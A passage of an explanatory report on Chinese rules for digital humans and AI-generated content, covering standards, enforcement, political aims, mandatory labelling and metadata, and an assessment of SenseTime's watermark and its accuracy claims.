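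Separate rules on human-like interaction date from July 2026. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, describes them as the latest part of a now largely complete regulatory system. The rules exclude ordinary customer service, so they should not cover a digital bank employee that checks balances. A digital relative that holds intimate conversations with a grieving customer would be much harder to exclude.

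Seko's users make entertainment for publication, so a studio that publishes a Seko series has to consider the rules for dramas as well as those for AI. The deep synthesis provisions require companies that provide online audiovisual programmes to follow the broadcasting authorities' rules too. Further rules for micro-dramas, which are series with very short episodes, followed in September 2026. A studio with permission to publish a series would still need the consent of any actor whose face appears in it.

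### SenseTime's part in writing the standards

SenseTime also helped draft GB/T 46483-2025, the national standard for customer-service digital humans. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so companies can choose whether to follow it unless a law or contract makes it binding.

SenseTime says in a December 2025 ethics brochure that in 2024 it promoted an industry standard for "trustworthy digital humans" covering content safety, privacy, identity recognition and reliable interaction. In 2025 the chair of its ethics committee became joint head of a national working group on AI governance standards. SenseTime says it has led or joined work on dozens of standards.

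A manufacturer can usefully help set a standard because it knows things about lip movements, delays and failures that a regulator may not. But taking part also lets a company favour requirements that its own products already meet, so compliance with such a standard is weaker evidence of safety than a test by someone with no stake in the result.

The provisions require service providers to have an ethics review system, and the brochure describes how SenseTime reviews its products. Reviewers grade each product's risk from E0, the lowest, to E4. Developers must change or abandon an E4 design. After launch, reviewers follow up on all E3 products and some E2 products. The brochure does not give the grades for SenseAvatar or SekoTalk, so outsiders cannot judge how strictly SenseTime applies the scale to them.

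### Enforcement so far

An early and visible use of the deep synthesis provisions came on 31 July 2023, when a major app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering services related to ChatGPT, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The operator told developers that their apps lacked the required licences and referred them to the provisions. The case concerned permission to operate rather than deepfakes, but it shows how much the rules depend on intermediaries, since one company cut off all these services without a court case against any of them.

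The CAC has also run broader campaigns, including one against the misuse of AI, such as face swaps and voice imitation. In June 2025 it reported the campaign's first results: it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. These totals combine many kinds of violation and do not measure how many victims of deepfakes got help. No public enforcement action under these rules is known to have named SenseTime.

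People whose likeness has been misused can also go to court. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings had been used to make a text-to-speech product. A media company held the copyright in the recordings and had passed them to a software company. The court found that copyright in a recording did not include permission to clone the voice, and ordered the two companies to pay 250,000 yuan. Other companies that had distributed or used the product without fault did not have to pay damages. By the same reasoning, owning an employee's staff photograph does not give a shop the right to animate it.

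In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion relevant to AI products. Such opinions guide how judges apply existing law and do not replace the filing and consent duties.

### Protection and political control

The best argument for the rules is that victims of deepfakes can rarely protect themselves. They may learn of a video only after it has spread, and they seldom know who made it. Identity checks and logs give investigators a starting point, and consent duties require businesses to ask before they copy someone. Filing also gives the regulator and the public some information about otherwise opaque systems. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes filing as a tool for algorithmic transparency that protects users.

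But the provisions also have openly political aims. Their stated purposes include promoting "core socialist values", and services must follow the "correct political direction" and guide public opinion correctly. They prohibit illegal activities that harm the "national image", and providers must look for "bad" as well as illegal information. The provisions don't define false news, so officials have wide discretion over what counts.

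A satirical video of an official that is clearly labelled as AI-made deceives nobody, so preventing fraud is no reason to restrict it. A provider might still block the video as politically harmful, and would have to report its maker if it judged the video illegal. The identity checks used to trace fraudsters would also help police find the maker.

Some rules serve one of the two purposes more than the other. The separate consent rule protects the person in the picture and gives the state little extra power over speech. The requirements on political direction and national image do not protect a shop assistant whose face an employer has copied. Identity checks, logs and content review serve both purposes, and their effect depends on what the authorities ask companies to look for. A country that wanted only protection against deepfakes could adopt the consent rule without the political requirements,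 but it would still have to decide how much anonymity to give up to make fraudsters traceable.

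## How is AI-made content labelled, and do the labels last?

Since 1 September 2025, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to give its output both an explicit label, which people can see or hear, and an implicit label, which is information in the file that software can read. SenseTime says some of its products also add a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels or sound.

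| Mark | What it holds | Who can read it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A notice that AI made the content | Anyone who sees or hears that part | Cropping, trimming or covering it |
| Implicit label | Whether AI made the file, whose tool made it, and a file number | Anyone with software that displays metadata | A screen recording, or a program that discards the data when saving |
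| Digital watermark | A short code | Someone with the right decoder and, for SenseTime's, a key | Heavy distortion or a deliberate attack |

Two documents took effect on that date. The labelling measures specify who has to label content and what platforms must check. The national standard GB 45438-2025 specifies what the labels look like and which data they contain. Its number has no "T", so it is mandatory. The standard classes watermarks as implicit labels but leaves them optional.

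Every generated file needs an implicit label. Explicit labels are for content that could confuse the public, and the standard's examples include generated faces, face swaps, imitated voices and videos made from text or pictures.

### Where the labels go

A written label must contain "人工智能" ("artificial intelligence") or "AI", plus "生成" ("generated") or "合成" ("synthesised"). The shortest version is "AI生成". Its position depends on the medium:

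- **Images:** The words go along an edge or in a corner, and their height is at least 5% of the picture's shortest side.
- **Video:** The same position and minimum height apply. The label must appear in the opening frames and stay for at least two seconds at normal speed. Further labels in the middle or at the end are optional.
- **Audio:** A voice says the words at normal speed, or the file plays the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Either can come at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between.
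- **Interactive services:** A written notice stays on screen near the content or elsewhere in the interface. This would suit a digital bank employee that answers questions.

The rule for video requires only a written label, so someone who extracts a cloned voice from a labelled video can get a recording with no audible warning.

### An example: a SenseAvatar video and an 8K image

The label on a SenseAvatar video of 1920 by 1080 pixels must be at least 54 pixels high, because the video's shortest side is 1080 pixels. At that height, "AI生成" is about 160 pixels wide and covers less than half a percent of the picture. On an 8K image of 7680 by 4320 pixels, the lettering must be at least 216 pixels high, which looks the same size when both fill the same screen. A vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels has the same 54-pixel minimum as the SenseAvatar video, which is less than 3% of the vertical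 video's height.

The minimum duration is also short. Two seconds is about 1% of a three-minute video, so anyone who starts watching late will miss the label.

Both files also need an implicit label, in a metadata field whose name contains "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. For a new SenseAvatar video, it would hold:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Label | 1, meaning that AI made the content (2 means "possibly" and 3 means "suspected") |
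| ContentProducer | SenseTime's name or code |
| ProduceID | SenseTime's unique number for this video |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional data from SenseTime for detecting tampering |
| ContentPropagator | At first the same as ContentProducer, later the platform that publishes the video |
| PropagateID | At first the same as ProduceID, later the platform's own number |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional data from the platform for detecting tampering |

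The 8K image has the same entries with its own number. None of the entries names the customer or the person in the picture. Anyone who reads the metadata can tell that SenseTime's tool made the video, but they need SenseTime's logs to find out who ordered it.

People can also forge metadata, for example by adding an AI label to a genuine video to discredit it. The reserved entries offer some protection. In the standard's example, the provider signs the metadata using a hash function, which produces a short code that changes whenever the data change. A forger can recalculate a plain hash, so the signature helps only if it depends on a secret key. This signature covers the metadata but not the picture, so someone could still copy a valid label from one file to another.

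### What platforms must check

Under the labelling measures, a platform that publishes users' content has to check each file's metadata for an implicit label. What it does next depends on what it finds:

1. If the metadata identify the content as AI-made, the platform adds a prominent notice saying so.
2. If there is no such label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the notice says that it may be AI-made.
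3. If there is neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, the notice says that it suspects AI made the content.

The platform then records its own name and a number in the metadata. It must also give users a way to declare AI-made content and remind them to do so.

A provider may give a customer a file without an explicit label on request. The user agreement must first make clear that the customer is responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep a record of who received the file for at least six months. The file must still carry the implicit label in its metadata. A shop that wants to design its own notice could therefore get a video with no visible label from SenseTime, but it would have to declare the video as AI-made when uploading it. If it didn't, the platform should still be able to detect this from the metadata.

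The measures prohibit people from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from supplying tools for that purpose.

It is unclear how consistently platforms follow these rules. There is no known independent count of labelled and unlabelled AI content on Chinese platforms since September 2025, and the regulator's campaign figures from June 2025 are too early to help. A simple test would be to upload the same AI-made videos to each platform, with and without metadata, and count the notices that appear.

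### Following a video from download to upload

Suppose a fraudster obtains a SenseAvatar video with all three marks. The explicit label appears in the bottom right corner for the first two seconds.

A fraudster can remove the explicit label by trimming the opening of a video or cropping the bottom of the picture. The metadata may survive, depending on the editing program. SenseTime says its watermark survives moderate cropping.

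Next, the fraudster sends the video through an app that re-encodes it (compresses it again into a new file). The metadata survive only if the app copies them into the new file, and many programs drop entries they don't recognise. Compression also discards fine detail, so the watermark survives only if enough of it is in the parts of the picture that compression keeps.

An accomplice then plays the video and records the screen, which creates a new file with none of SenseTime's metadata. The watermark now has to withstand resizing, another round of compression and possibly a change of frame rate. The published claims about SenseTime's watermark cover resizing, compression and combinations of changes, but not screen recording.

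When the accomplice uploads the recording, the platform finds no explicit label and no metadata. Unless the accomplice says the video is fake, the platform has to rely on detection software, which often misses fakes from unfamiliar generators. The video may still contain the watermark, but the platform cannot read it without SenseTime's decoder and key, and the standard doesn't require platforms to check for watermarks.

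Honest users can also lose the labels by forwarding a video or saving a clip. The two compulsory labels therefore work best when nobody is trying to deceive anyone and the file goes straight from the generator to the platform. Content that someone makes at home with SenseTime's downloadable models may have no labels.

### SenseTime's watermark

SenseTime (2023) announced its watermark on 18 July 2023 as part of SenseTrust and said that SenseMirage and SenseAvatar already used it. SenseTime's 2023 ethics white paper describes the watermark as a combination of frequency analysis, deep learning and diffusion models, but does not give its exact design.

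Frequency analysis treats a picture as a sum of patterns, from broad shading to fine grain. A watermarking program can make some of these patterns slightly stronger or weaker to represent the ones and zeros of a code. Each change affects a wide area, so losing part of the picture need not destroy the whole code.

Deep learning can find better places to hide the code. In a typical system, one neural network adds the code to a picture and another tries to read it back. Between the two, the training program crops, blurs or compresses the picture, then adjusts both networks to reduce the errors. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, express the aim as making this total as small as possible:

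error in the recovered code + λ × change to the picture

The number λ sets the balance between the two. A low value allows more change to the picture, which generally makes the watermark more durable but easier to notice.

SenseTime's watermark holds 256 bits, enough for 32 characters of plain text. That can't fit all the metadata, but it can easily fit a number that points to a record in the company's logs. Reading the watermark requires a special decoder and an exclusive key.

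SenseTime says the watermark can also reveal tampering. The company suggests the watermark could interfere with attempts to make a deepfake from a marked picture, but gives no results for this.

### What does "99%+" mean?

The white paper gives an extraction accuracy of "99%+" under "different degrees of interference", such as cropping and compression. It doesn't state how severe the interference was, how many files SenseTime tested, or whether the figure refers to single bits or complete codes.

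The last point makes a large difference. If 99% of the bits are right, a 256-bit code contains 2.56 errors on average. Assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of reading the whole code correctly is

0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.076

or less than 8%. A system can repair a few errors by using some of the bits as checks, but this leaves fewer for the message. If the figure refers to complete codes instead, only about one file in 100 fails.

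Even a code with a few errors can show that a file is marked. A decoder that looks for one particular code in an unmarked picture should match about 128 of the 256 bits by luck, like a series of coin tosses. The chance of matching 192 or more is below one in 100 trillion. A watermark of this size can have very few false alarms if the decoder's errors on unmarked pictures are random. SenseTime hasn't published a false alarm rate.

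The accuracy figure is also weak evidence of how well the watermark resists deliberate attacks, because a watermark that survives ordinary compression can still fail against someone who knows how it works. Ren and colleagues distinguish removal, in which an attacker destroys the code but keeps the picture usable, from forgery, in which the attacker inserts a chosen code.

*Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, a workshop report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, gives a longer list of changes the watermark can withstand, including moderate cropping, replaced pixels, compression, zooming, rotation, noise, blurring and combinations of these. According to the report, the watermark works on bitmap images, vector graphics, video and audio, while SenseTime's white paper also includes text. The ITU passage describes SenseTime's solution but doesn't mention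 any test by the ITU, so it doesn't confirm the company's claims.

### Has anyone outside SenseTime tested it?

No published outside test of SenseTime's watermark is known, although there are plenty of methods for running one. *UniMark* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit that adds watermarks or visible labels to files, damages the files and checks what remains. Its image test uses 25 kinds of distortion. The video test drops or averages frames, and the audio test adds noise, stretches the sound or compresses it to MP3. The toolkit measures bit accuracy, the share of the code that the decoder recovers, and the true positive rate, the share of marked files that it recognises. Reporting both would remove the ambiguity in SenseTime's figure. The paper describes these tests but gives no robustness results, so it doesn't show which watermarks last longest.

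An outsider could easily distort a SenseAvatar video but would need SenseTime's decoder to check whether the watermark had survived. In 2023 the company said it had made its watermarking available through an open platform for AI safety, which may let researchers run this test.

Video and sound deserve the most attention in such a test. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found little research on watermarks designed specifically for AI-generated video. Developers often marked each frame as a separate image, which slowed generation and ignored the links between frames. For audio, a major unsolved problem was recapture, in which someone plays a sound aloud and records it again. Fraudsters do much the same when they play a cloned voice over the telephone.

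Li and colleagues also distinguish watermarks that a model adds during generation from those that a separate program adds afterwards. The second kind works with any generator, but a person who runs an open model can skip that program.

### SenseTime's stated policy and practice

The closest thing to an outside check is a 2023 rating from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which gave SenseAvatar "L3 Excellent Level" in its first evaluations of how digital human platforms manage generated content. SenseTime links the rating to the platform's protection against forgery and its ability to trace content. However, SenseTime has published no watermark measurements from the evaluation, which took place two years before the current labelling rules.

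The 2023 white paper describes a system in which software and human reviewers check what customers submit and what the models produce. Explicit labels state that the content is synthetic and identify the model and the service, and a watermark makes the content traceable.

The white paper also describes tests of each product. SenseTime tested how SenseMirage responded to politically and ethically sensitive prompts. For SenseAvatar, it measured whether expressions and mouth movements matched the speech, how well the system handled accents and background noise, and how securely it treated data. The list includes no test of whether a customer could impersonate someone without permission, the most obvious danger of such a product. SenseTime said it would share the results only with selected recipients, for safety reasons.

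SenseTime's later documents focus on procedures. Its December 2025 ethics brochure makes traceability a design principle, meaning that developers should be able to trace an output to the model and data behind it and know who was responsible at each stage. SenseTime also acknowledges there that existing tests don't fully cover the new risks of large models and that standards for assessing false information are urgently needed. It plans to publish reports on its ethics reviews in 2026 or 2027.

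SenseTime's *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), its latest sustainability report, explains the risk grades more fully. Grade E3, the highest SenseTime allows, covers products that directly affect matters such as personal rights or public safety, and requires strict review at every stage. A tool that copies people's faces and voices seems to belong in that grade. The company also says that in 2025 it upgraded its tests of generative products for harmful content and resistance to attack.

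In that report, SenseTime recorded no violations concerning product information and labelling in 2025, but this category covers how it describes and markets its products and has little to do with deepfakes. The lack of customer complaints also reveals little about deepfakes, because people whose faces are copied are usually not SenseTime's customers.

How SenseTime labels SenseAvatar videos today is unconfirmed. SenseMirage adds a visible line by default, according to the manual online in June 2026. The statement that both products use the watermark dates from 2023 and is not repeated in the ethics brochure or in the sustainability report's chapters on ethics, product safety and information security. Customers can check for the two compulsory labels by watching the first two seconds of a video and looking for the "AIGC" field in its metadata, but they cannot check for the watermark themselves.
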